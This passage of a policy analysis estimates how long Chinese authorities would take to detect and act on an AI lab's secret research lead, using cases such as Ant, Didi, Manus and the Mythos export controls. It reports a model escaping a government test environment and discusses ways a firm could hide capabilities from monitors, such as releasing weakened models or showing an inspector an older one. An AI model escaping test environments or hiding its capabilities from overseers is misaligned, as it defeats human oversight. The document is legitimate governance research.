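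Much of a firm's incentive to tell officials about a jump in capability comes from wanting to release a model, since it needs the regulator's goodwill to do so. If the firm plans to use the model only internally, it has no approval to seek, and telling officials might bring restrictions. It could also tell them the truth too vaguely to alert them. A founder might say that AI was making the engineers much more productive, and an official who had heard the same from every other company would have no obvious reason to ask for details.

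### Release and outside use

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, one of China's most capable models, in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. ChinaTalk observed that the model came out "seemingly without close scrutiny", much as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had. Private conversations with the CAC would leave no public trace, so officials may have examined the model without outsiders knowing. ChinaTalk's Lily Ottinger wondered whether the wait before publishing the weights meant that labs were becoming more careful. Still, the release is some evidence against a demanding review before launch, and it is the best recent case available.

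K3 also surprised people whose job is to follow Chinese AI. Zakaria said that Americans in the field had thought the United States was pulling further ahead, until GLM-5.2 and then K3 changed their minds. They had been judging Chinese labs by the models already on the market. Chinese officials have better access, but those who rely on public releases could make the same mistake.

Once a model is public, outsiders can find things that the developer and the regulator missed. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The American security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Chinese officials could learn about either incident from the news, but outsiders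 cannot discover such things about an unreleased model.

Public models are also becoming a poorer guide to the capabilities firms have internally. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models before release, and that Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship. In August, Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights. These precautions suggest that firms respond to signals from Beijing, which should make early disclosure more likely. But officials who tested only the reduced version of a model would underestimate what the original could do.

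### Getting the message to the top

By this point, perhaps a middle-ranking CAC official or a city government that supports the firm would have the facts, but they would still have to convince someone with the power to act. A junior official could damage his career by raising a false alarm about a national champion, so he might reasonably wait for a second result.

Senior officials who were told of a jump in capability would probably ask experts about it. Ottinger points out in ChinaTalk's article that everyone in China with the technical knowledge to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. An adviser close to the firm pulling ahead might play down the danger, while one from a rival might exaggerate it to bring restrictions on a competitor. Officials who suspected that motive could then dismiss a true warning.

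Companies also exaggerate their own achievements. In July 2026, the security company Qihoo 360 was claiming that its AI was in the same class as Mythos, the American model known for its hacking ability, and the ChinaTalk podcast treated the claim as a joke. Officials who had heard several such boasts would want independent evidence, which may be hard to get. One Chinese researcher told Lingua Sinica that people did not consider domestic benchmarks reliable, and so looked to Western evaluators instead. Those evaluators would have no access to a secret model.

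A report about hacking would probably get officials' attention fastest. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September 2026 the CAC official Wang Lihong warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. That month the minister of state security wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. These officials already accept that hacking ability matters. A report that a laboratory's research had become five times as fast would need more explanation, because the danger would come from what the firm might build several months later.

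Outlook India reported that the state had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. So officials would depend heavily on the firm's own account unless they ordered an investigation. That could change if the planned rules on a model's whole life, which Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* described in November, require firms to disclose what their internal models can do.

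### Staff, rivals and electricity

The firm would struggle to keep a large acceleration secret. China's best AI researchers form a small, close circle, and companies poach each other's employees. An engineer who moved to a competitor would know whether their old lab had begun to work in an entirely different way, even without taking documents. Investors and former colleagues might also notice that the firm had stopped hiring or that its senior people were unusually busy.

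An alarmed employee could go directly to the authorities, but might not know where to start. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical scenario to look for gaps in American preparations. In it, an American company's new model speeds up its research about tenfold, and some of its staff worry about national security but do not know whom to contact or when the government would take them seriously. A Chinese engineer might have a similar problem. China's incident rules provide for a hotline, 12387, and encourage individuals to report major cyber incidents, but the hotline's staff will presumably be expecting reports of data leaks rather than of a jump in AI capability.

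Rivals have the expertise to recognise a breakthrough and a motive to report it, and they may have some of the evidence. On the ChinaTalk podcast, the host Jordan Schneider says that all of Moonshot's computing comes from Alibaba, which is also a competitor and an investor. Alibaba could presumably see if Moonshot suddenly began using Alibaba's chips very differently, though this would not show what the experiments had found. But a rival that worked out the method might prefer to copy it quietly rather than report it, at least until it had caught up.

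Electricity use is harder to conceal. A large computing cluster needs a great deal of power, and the state-owned supplier can measure how much it uses, which would help officials detect a secret data centre. But a firm speeding up through better software would not need to build one. It could move its existing chips from serving customers to running experiments, and its electricity use might hardly change.

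Zhang also says in the ChinaTalk article that satellite pictures are an imprecise guide to a data centre's computing power, because outsiders cannot tell which chips it holds or how heavily it uses them. This is a much greater obstacle for foreign analysts than for Beijing, which could send inspectors to find out. But officials would need a reason to send them, and they could not learn what the firm's models could do by counting its chips.

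### Gradual progress and sudden jumps

If a firm accelerated gradually over two years, officials would have many chances to notice. The firm would probably release several models, and some of its staff would leave. A rival might complain, or an AI agent might break into a computer system. Officials could miss most of these warnings and still find out in time.

Compounding progress gives officials much less useful warning. In the 17-month example, they could correctly judge the firm's progress normal for about a year. Officials who could recognise a seven-month lead would do so at that point, with roughly five months left. If they became convinced only when the lead reached 14 months, they would have less than two months.

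Those figures also hold only if officials can see the lead. If the firm held back its best models, officials might think its progress had stalled. A long silence from a laboratory that used to publish every few months could make people suspicious, but the firm could blame failed training runs or chip shortages, which also delay releases. It could also keep releasing modest improvements, so that its progress would look ordinary until very late.

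### How long detection might take

Nobody has measured this delay for an AI firm's internal research, so the figures below are judgements.

| Estimate | What would have to happen | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The firm tells the CAC early, and senior officials take the report seriously at once | 1 month |
| Middle | Researchers need a month to be sure, the news stays inside for three more, and officials need another month to be convinced | 5 months |
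| High | The firm's releases look ordinary, insiders keep quiet, and officials dismiss the first warnings | 12 months |

The middle estimate is longer than the 84 days in the Medicare case because faster research is harder to recognise than a break-in. It assumes the advance would stay inside the firm for less than the six months that OpenAI held back GPT-4, since Chinese laboratories are under pressure to release quickly and rivals hire their staff. Both comparisons are loose, and a delay of three months or eight would not be surprising.

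The low estimate depends on the firm's cooperation, so it is least plausible for a firm that intends to defy the state. It is more plausible if the founder is loyal, or if the firm does not yet realise where its research is leading. The delay could exceed the high estimate, since a firm that kept its secret well enough could gain a decisive lead before officials knew anything. A faster takeoff might shorten the delay somewhat by producing startling results sooner, but officials would still need time to check the results and persuade their superiors.

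## How long Beijing takes to decide and act

The decision delay is the time senior officials take to agree on an order once they accept that a laboratory's progress is dangerous. Beijing has never faced this decision about one of its own AI firms, so the nearest evidence is from cases with known dates in which officials stopped a company from doing something or wrote new rules for AI.

Each case in the table began with a public event, such as a speech, a share listing or a product launch, so officials could have learned of it almost at once. The days between that event and the official act are therefore mostly the time officials took to decide. With an unreleased model, officials might first need months to find out about it, and would then need time to decide.

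| Case | Trigger | First official act | Binding act | Days to first act | Days to binding act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | 24 Oct 2020: Jack Ma's speech | 2 Nov: regulators summon Ma | 3 Nov: Shanghai exchange halts the listing | 9 | 10 |
| Didi | 30 June 2021: New York listing | 2 July: CAC opens a review | 4 July: CAC orders the app's removal | 2 | 4 |
| Generative AI rules | 30 Nov 2022: ChatGPT's launch | 11 Apr 2023: CAC publishes a draft | 15 Aug 2023: rules take effect | 132 | 258 |
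| Manus | 29 Dec 2025: Meta's purchase | Jan 2026: commerce ministry announces an assessment | 27 Apr 2026: state planner prohibits the deal | 3–33 | 119 |
| AI export controls | 7 Apr 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos | About early June: ministry talks with laboratories | 16 Oct: registration of transfers begins | About 60 | 192 |
| Inquiry into AI laboratories | About 10 Sept 2026: Anthropic's report on misuse | By 22 Sept: CAC summons seven firms | None by 22 Sept | About 12 or fewer | – |

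*Day counts start from the trigger. The range for Manus covers the whole of January.*

### When officials already had the power

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told a financial conference in Shanghai on 24 October 2020 that China's banks had a "pawnshop mentality" and that its regulators were holding back innovation. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share listing in history. Financial regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that Xi had personally made the decision.

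Regulators could already summon executives and the exchange could already suspend a listing, so neither needed a new law. On the day they met Ma, nine days after his speech, regulators also published draft rules for online lending. They had probably done part of the work before he spoke, because nine days is hardly enough time to write such rules. The decision may therefore have taken longer than the ten days on record.

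The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from signing up new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the company's app. The CAC did not finish its investigation until 21 July 2022, 386 days after the listing, when it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Officials could also restrict an AI laboratory before finishing an inquiry, which would help them if they were still unsure what its model could do.

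A ministry can also move quickly by adding to a list it already controls. Beijing added algorithms to its catalogue of controlled technology exports in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026). Trump signed his order against the app on 6 August, and the Chinese ministries published the new list 22 days later, on 28 August.

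The most recent fast case involves the AI laboratories themselves. In a report covered in the press on 10 September 2026, Anthropic said that seven Chinese firms had been relaying their customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers, so Chinese users' data might have reached an American company. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 22 September the CAC had summoned all seven firms and was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose staff it had questioned. This account rests on a single report by the technology news site The Information, which Stan's outlet could not independently verify.

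If the account is right, the CAC can call the leaders of the main laboratories to a meeting within about two weeks of learning of a problem. It does not need a court's approval to do so. However, it had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. It had also concentrated on the two firms that Anthropic described in most detail, although Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges. Officials seem to have followed the clearest evidence, and the case for acting against a secret research programme might not be clear.

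### When officials needed a new rule

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days later, and the final rules took effect on 15 August, 258 days after the launch.

Much of the time between the draft and the final rules was spent bargaining. The draft would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softening the draft, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied in private. The final version, published in July, included many of the changes they had asked for.

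Regulators could still act in the meantime. The CAC's rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, and Nikkei Asia reported in February that regulators had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT to their users. The CAC also adapted the registration system it had built for recommendation algorithms. So 258 days is a fair measure of how long Beijing took to write a new set of rules, but officials gave some orders much sooner.

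Officials writing the 2023 rules wanted an industry that could catch up with America, so they had good reason to ask companies what they could accept. They would not consult a firm about an order to seize its computers. An emergency rule could presumably skip public comment, but ministries would still have to agree among themselves.

### Meta and Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. A Chinese start-up founded it, then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta bought the company for a reported $2 billion. Manus dates the purchase to 29 December 2025, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

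The commerce ministry said in January that it would work with other agencies to assess whether Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus complied with Chinese law. The state planner (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the antitrust regulator joined the review, and in March the authorities stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The planner ordered the purchase undone in a brief statement on 27 April, Small (2026) reported in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. That was 119 days after the purchase.

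Officials already had a working legal mechanism, the security review of foreign investment, and still took four months, though some of the delay may have been deliberate. A person briefed on the planner's thinking told the *Financial Times* that the order was partly a warning against similar deals and partly a way to build leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. If so, officials may have been ready to act sooner.

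By then Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its products. On 12 June, Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data by 24 August. That date was 119 days after the order, so carrying out the decision took about as long as Beijing had taken to make it.

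Manus was probably an easier case for Beijing than a laboratory with a dangerous model would be. The purchase was public, both companies eventually complied, and the order was still enforceable after a few months' delay. But the parties were largely outside China, as a firm in Hangzhou would not be, and that must have slowed the separation.

### The response to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of large, mostly American companies so they could repair their systems. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated the first reactions in China. Few commentators there openly doubted Anthropic's claims. Analysts at the consultancy IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals used much of the software in which Mythos had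 found flaws, but Chinese security companies had no access to the model or the repairs.

People in China who followed AI closely therefore understood the problem within days. It is less clear when ministers understood it. A group of Chinese legal experts met in May and proposed three levels of control for open-source AI, with a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced ones and a ban on releasing the most sensitive models. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. In early June the authorities tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data, but the change covered far more than AI.

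The commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June 2026, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July carried by The Straits Times. Officials from the state planner also attended. They discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones, and making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under national security law. They also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos.

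Regulators were still consulting AI and chip companies on 21 July, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The draft appeared on 16 October, 192 days after Anthropic's announcement. It added 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI.

Some of the additions closely match the worry about Mythos. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists a proposed ban on exporting AI systems that write malicious code and disguise it well enough to attack infrastructure, defence or government networks. Exporters would need a licence for AI that finds software vulnerabilities, the weights and source code of the most powerful models, some chip designs, and the technology that links more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster.

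The draft was milder than some of the ideas from the summer. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and online services, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). As in 2023, companies had been consulted and the result left them room to do business, although outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' lobbying changed the outcome.

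The temporary registration requirement took effect on the day the ministries published the draft, even for exports already under way. The commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), also lets the ministry require registration in other circumstances by issuing a further notice. The ministry's spokesperson said that registration would help officials learn what companies wanted to export and guard against risks, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry based the temporary measure on the existing Foreign Trade Law, so once the ministries had agreed on a list, they could impose part of the new system immediately.

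The comment period closed on 15 November. Two developers had registered within a week, but five weeks after the announcement Akin still considered it unsettled which activities companies had to register. On 3 December, 240 days after the Mythos announcement, the catalogue was still a draft, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Even under the final system, officials would have 30 business days to consider an exporter's first application and another 15 to grant the licence once the exporter had signed a contract, about nine weeks in total.

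The commerce ministry completed other controls much faster. On 30 November it announced that exports of some legged robots and their software would require a licence from 29 December, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* reported. These controls came under the separate system for goods with both civilian and military uses. Nobody outside the ministry knows how long it had been preparing them, so the 29 days cover only the time between the announcement and the controls taking effect.

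The link between Mythos and the October draft is fairly loose. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, connects the controls to Beijing's worries about models like Mythos, but the Manus deal and the growing popularity of Chinese models abroad also gave officials reasons to act. The ministry called the revision routine. A consultant quoted by Bloomberg disagreed, and the revision covers industries in which China is gaining an edge, which suggests a larger purpose.

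More importantly, all of these controls concern transfers abroad. They are evidence of how quickly Chinese ministries can agree on AI rules, but not of how Beijing would treat a domestic challenger. A model that threatened the Party's rule would probably come to the Politburo's attention faster than a licensing dispute, but officials might hesitate to stop a national champion.

### Why the state is both slow and sudden

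Didi was removed from the app stores within four days, while the export catalogue was still a draft after eight months. Legal powers explain part of the difference, as do rivalry between ministries, officials who hold back bad news, and the limited attention of the few people who can settle disputes.

Ministries gain from controlling an issue. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a ministry's place in the order of signatures on a major regulation affects its budget and its officials' careers. The CAC gained influence when Beijing wanted control, and the state planner did when Beijing wanted growth. A laboratory that suddenly tripled its pace would probably interest both, along with the science ministry and the security services. The planner might see the success it had been funding, while the Ministry of State Security might see a threat. Neither could overrule the other, so the leadership would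 have to settle the disagreement.

*Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, by Kwan Nok Chan and Shuang Zhao (2016), explains why a government like China's might alternate between inaction and drastic change. (Kwan Nok Chan is not one of the two Chans cited earlier for work on AI.) An authoritarian government lacks the free press, competitive elections and independent groups that would tell it when a policy was failing. Small problems therefore accumulate unnoticed, or at least unanswered, until one becomes too large to ignore, and the government then makes a large correction at once. This can happen even though it has fewer of the obstacles, such as courts, legislatures and opposition parties, that can keep a democracy from adjusting smoothly.

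A test of this idea on Chinese public spending found the expected pattern of long periods with little change and occasional very large shifts. Budgets differ greatly from AI emergencies, and a yearly budget cannot show whether officials reacted in days or in months. The mechanism still seems relevant because officials usually act in response to visible trouble, and a firm hiding its best model would keep that trouble out of sight.

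Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) is more directly relevant because it covers China's regulation of its technology companies. Zhang says the top leaders set the direction but have little time for any one industry. While the leaders favour growth, agencies have little reason to confront successful companies. When the leaders signal displeasure, agencies compete to show that they are enforcing the new line, and they often go too far. This damages investment, which leads the leaders to relax the policy. On this account, agencies moved quickly against Ant and Didi because their earlier inaction had left them with a stock of complaints that they finally had permission to act on.

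The early weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan followed a similar course. A doctor, Zhang Jixian, reported a group of unusual pneumonia cases on 27 December 2019. Police reprimanded another doctor, Li Wenliang, on 3 January for warning his colleagues. Local officials then reported no new cases for nearly two weeks, while the city and province held their annual political meetings. The mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a government adviser, confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, and Xi issued a public instruction to contain it. Three days later the authorities sealed off Wuhan, which has 11 million people.

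Xi issued his public instruction 24 days after the first doctor's report, and the lockdown began three days later. Officials had to both detect the outbreak and decide how to respond in those 24 days, and part of the delay arose because doctors did not know at first how the virus spread. But Xi later said that he had given orders about the outbreak at a Politburo meeting on 7 January. If that is right, his awareness of the outbreak was not enough to produce drastic action. He apparently also had to believe that the danger was large, and he might take longer to be convinced by a report about faster AI research than by one about a disease.

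### Whether newer institutions have shortened the delay

Beijing has tried to fix some of these problems, so delays from 2020 or 2023 may be a poor guide to the next crisis. The Central Science and Technology Commission, set up in 2023, gives the Party leadership a body that can settle disputes over research policy. At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The guidelines of October 2026 repeated the call for warning and response systems. In September China and the United States also agreed on a channel to communicate about incidents involving advanced AI, so Beijing now needs someone ready to respond.

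The recent record gives this view limited support. If the CAC did summon seven laboratories within about two weeks, it was already paying attention to them. Ministries also imposed a binding requirement 192 days after Mythos, compared with 258 days after ChatGPT. But the draft took 60 days longer than the one in 2023. Two cases with different subjects and lead ministries cannot show whether Beijing is getting faster or slower.

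After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the Chinese government built an electronic system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to the national disease-control centre, so that local officials could not suppress the reports. But hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who wanted to control what went into the system. An early-warning system for AI would have the same weakness if the people entering the information worked for the laboratory or the city promoting it.

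Such a system would also need a plan for responding to warnings. If officials agreed in advance which measurements were alarming and who could halt a training run, they might save weeks. No public source describes a plan that specific. A secret one could exist, in which case the delays in the table would be too long.

### The American order on Fable 5

The United States faced a comparable decision in June 2026 and responded quickly but with poor preparation. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By 8 July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos remained available only to trusted American organisations.

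Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable on 9 June, so the government probably took less than three weeks to restrict the model and a few more weeks to reverse itself. No company could have carried out the order as written, which suggests that officials were improvising. The same could happen in Beijing, where regulators have more freedom to act first but may understand an unreleased model less well. If they rushed out an order that missed its target, the dangerous system would keep running.

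### The years before the trigger

The short delays in the table depend heavily on when the count starts. In 2013 Ant's predecessor launched Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund that became the world's largest within a few years. Regulators tolerated most of the company's expansion into lending, insurance and investment. The state took about seven years to halt the company's rise, if the count starts in 2013 rather than with Ma's speech. Similarly, Didi took over Uber's Chinese business in 2016 and dominated the market for five years before the CAC opened its review.

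Officials were familiar with these companies long before they acted. They knew who ran them, what data they held and which licences they needed, and could see what damage a crackdown would do. They would not have years to get to know a laboratory that became dangerous within a few months. The fast cases may therefore show how quickly the state can act on a familiar problem, rather than on a new one such as an AI emergency.

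Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Ant and Didi because the state did something dramatic. They are much less likely to remember a warning that several ministries discussed and then dropped. A list of completed actions also leaves out decisions that are still delayed, because they have no end date to count. One example is China's plan for a comprehensive national AI law, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing put off during its push for growth, making smaller changes to existing rules instead.

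The sample may make Beijing look too slow, because none of these companies threatened the state's survival. Ma had embarrassed regulators, and Meta wanted to buy a start-up. The leadership might decide within hours, as governments sometimes do in a military crisis, but only once it believed that a firm was about to escape its control.

### How long a decision might take

The estimates below are judgements based on the cases above.

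| What officials use | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers | 3 days | 3 weeks | 4 months |
| New powers | 5 weeks | 6 months | 9 months |

For existing powers, the low figure matches the three days between Xi's instruction on COVID-19 and the Wuhan lockdown, and is close to the two to four days in the Didi case. The middle figure is somewhat longer than the ten days for Ant, because officials would be less sure of their facts and would be acting against a company they had probably praised. The middle figure is also close to the 22 days Beijing took to add algorithms to the export list. The high figure is the time the Manus case took.

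The low figure for new powers also comes from the epidemic. China's legislature banned the trade in wild animals for food on 24 February 2020, 35 days after Xi's public instruction. The middle figure is about the time from Mythos to compulsory registration, and the high figure is about the time from ChatGPT to the rules on generative AI. The true upper limit could be much higher, since ministries may never agree on a new power.

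The row that applies would depend largely on who made the decision. The 2023 rules exempt internal research, so a regulator who wanted to halt a training run would have to interpret another power broadly or wait for a new one, and a cautious ministry might wait. Xi would not need to wait, because with his approval police could detain a founder or close a building under existing laws. Officials could later work out the legal basis for keeping control of the model.

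## Controls put in place before a lead appears

Xi could order a raid within hours, but he would first have to hear about the danger and believe it. Controls set up before a firm gets ahead could alert him sooner, or let lower officials act without waiting for him. China already has several, but officials designed most of them to police online content or keep technology in the country, so they may reveal little about how fast a laboratory's research is advancing.

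| Control | Delay it mainly shortens | What is documented at leading developers | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident officials | Detection | A city official assigned to Alibaba in 2019 | Any official based at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu |
| Party cells | Detection | A general duty on companies to form them | What cells in AI start-ups do |
| Golden shares (small state stakes with special rights) | Detection and execution | A state-appointed director at a ByteDance subsidiary | Whether the director hears about model training |
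| State investment | Detection | Stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu | Whether these investors see unreleased results |
| Approval of foreign travel | Execution | Restrictions on staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek | How many people they cover |
| Review before release | Detection | Content checks on public models | Tests of a model's ability to do AI research |

### Officials inside the company

In August 2015 the Ministry of Public Security announced that it would open "network security offices" inside major internet companies. Deputy minister Chen Zhimin said that police would then catch online crime "at the earliest possible point" (The Japan Times, 2015). Radio Free Asia's *China to Send Police Officers Into Internet Companies to Curb 'Lawbreaking'* (2015) quotes a ministry statement about expanding its existing police stations, so some companies presumably already had officers on site.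 The targets included terrorism, fraud, the theft of personal data and "rumors", according to ChinaFile's *Sorry China, the Internet You're Looking for Does Not Exist*, and the ministry gave no timetable.

Such officers would mainly shorten the execution delay, because they know the building and the staff and could keep people away from the machines until help arrived. But an officer looking for fraud has no particular reason to ask how a training run went.

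Hangzhou's city government used a milder control in September 2019, when it assigned officials to 100 local companies. Alibaba's was Huang Xuefeng, from the city's digital resources bureau, according to the South China Morning Post's *China assigns officials to 100 companies in nation's cradle of private enterprises*. The officials were to spend 12 months helping with project approvals and carrying messages between the companies and the city. Alibaba said the official assigned to it would not interfere in its operations. Other local governments had similar schemes, and Shanxi province had sent 15,000 Party cadres to 5,400 companies that March.

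CNN's *China is sending government officials into companies like Alibaba and Geely* (2019) described a document, posted online by a local industry official, that showed the payments company Ant was also on the list. If the document was accurate, the city assigned Ant an official about a year before Jack Ma's speech. Regulators still halted Ant's share listing only at the last moment. The official's term may have ended by then, and nobody had asked him to watch Ant's lending, so this is weak evidence against resident officials in general, but it suggests that they make little difference when they aren't assigned to watch the relevant activity.

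### What a resident official would need

An official posted to an AI laboratory could in principle detect a breakthrough much sooner. The middle estimate of the detection delay is five months, and news of the breakthrough stays inside the firm for three of them. A good official might remove most of those three months.

To detect a lead, a liaison officer stationed at the firm would have to see the training results, which requires access to its internal systems. A founder who wanted to mislead him could show him an older model or run the important experiments on computers he did not know about. The officer would also have to understand what he saw. If he normally deals with business approvals, he probably could not tell a lasting change in the pace of research from one lucky test score.

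If the government's representative did understand, he would need to report directly to someone with the power to act. Hangzhou's representatives reported to the city government, which has reasons to play down bad news about a local company.

The firm might also win over an official posted there with friendship, money or the promise of a job. Zhou Jiangyong, Hangzhou's Party secretary, had promised that the city's scheme would send only "outstanding cadres" to its biggest companies. The Party expelled him in January 2022, accusing him of supporting the "disorderly expansion" of capital. Shortly before, a state media documentary had described how he helped his younger brother's business, which had received investment from a firm controlled by Ant, according to finews.asia's *China Expels Party Chief of Ant's Headquarter City*. Caixin's *Former Party Chief of Hangzhou Gets Suspended Death Sentence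 for Bribery* (2023) reports that a court gave him that sentence in July 2023 for taking more than 180 million yuan ($25 million) in bribes over two decades. These accounts contain no accusations against the officials he sent into companies, but those officials reported to a government whose leader's family had taken money from a business on the scheme's list.

An official may be fairly likely to meet each requirement but unlikely to meet all four. Suppose the chance of meeting each is 80% and the chances are independent. The official then has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of meeting all four. If doing so saves three months, the average saving is 1.2 months. At 60% each, the chance falls to 13% and the average saving to about 12 days. These percentages are invented, and the real chances are not independent. Someone who can read training results has probably worked in the same small circle of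 laboratories and may hope to work there again, so expertise could make loyalty less certain. Replacing the official every year would limit friendships with the firm, but each newcomer would have to learn the work from the beginning.

No public report places such an official inside DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. DeepSeek's known ties to the state are more distant. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* reports that DeepSeek's founder spoke at a State Council meeting, its predecessor held official "high-tech enterprise" status, and one of its companies helped draft a national data-security standard. The foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* describes a "chain leader" system that DeepSeek's home province, Zhejiang, has run since 2019, in which senior local officials work closely with the heads of industry associations. Through these ties, officials know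 whom to call, but the ties do not put anyone near the experiments. Beijing could have posted people secretly, and would have good reason not to announce it.

### Party cells

A Party cell might meet some of the requirements that an outsider would not, because its members work for the company. A researcher who belongs to the Party can see the results and understand them. CNN reported that a central directive of November 2018 told every company with more than three Party members, including private and foreign firms, to set up a Party committee. These committees are supposed to make sure that private companies obey the law, and in state-owned companies they also take part in decisions. Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* says that Xi began a much larger effort to restore the Party's authority over the economy in mid-2021.

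The leading AI developers almost certainly employ enough Party members for the duty to have a Party cell to apply. Claims about how these cells behave are assumptions. A cell might meet mostly to study speeches, and its secretary might be a manager whose salary and promotion depend on the founder. Party membership also seems uncommon at the top of the industry. WireScreen counted seven members among 52 prominent people in Chinese AI, of whom one was a chief executive and the rest were officials and laboratory directors.

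A party cell would help the party-state learn of a lead sooner if one member reported it outside the firm. That employee would risk a well-paid job, and perhaps valuable shares, on a judgement that colleagues might dispute.

### Golden shares and state money

A "golden share" is a small stake, often 1%, that gives the state outsized rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. It appointed Wu Shugang, an official with a background in propaganda. The subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese news and video services, so the arrangement fits the state's interest in content better than any interest in AI research.

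A director can ask for budgets and plans, which might reveal that the company had moved thousands of chips from customer services to internal research. The director could also give the state a lawful voice inside the firm during a takeover. But directors usually rely on summaries that managers prepare, and a founder could describe a breakthrough as an efficiency programme.

In early 2025, Smith's *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens* listed golden shares, board seats and direct state funding as signs that Beijing was drawing DeepSeek closer. The funding came in 2026, but the public record shows no veto or board seat for the national AI fund, and its 0.28% stake is too small to block decisions by ordinary vote.

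State money has spread much more widely than special rights have. Government-linked investors made fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures that Fortune cited. Moonshot's new shareholders in May 2026 included China Mobile, a Beijing AI fund and a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group (Cheng, 2026). An investor can ask questions and threaten to withhold the next payment, but the threat is weak against a company with many other funding offers. An investor whose stake is rising in value also has a financial reason to want sudden progress to continue.

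The state planner also limits who else may invest. In late April 2026 it told Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept American capital without its clearance, according to Fortune. That should shorten the time between an order from Beijing and a firm carrying it out. Manus took months to separate from Meta after Beijing ordered it to, and a firm without powerful foreign owners would have fewer people to negotiate with.

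### Permission to travel

By May 2026 officials were requiring some AI researchers, founders and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, said that officials chose people by their importance to the country rather than by seniority or employer. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but didn't need permission.

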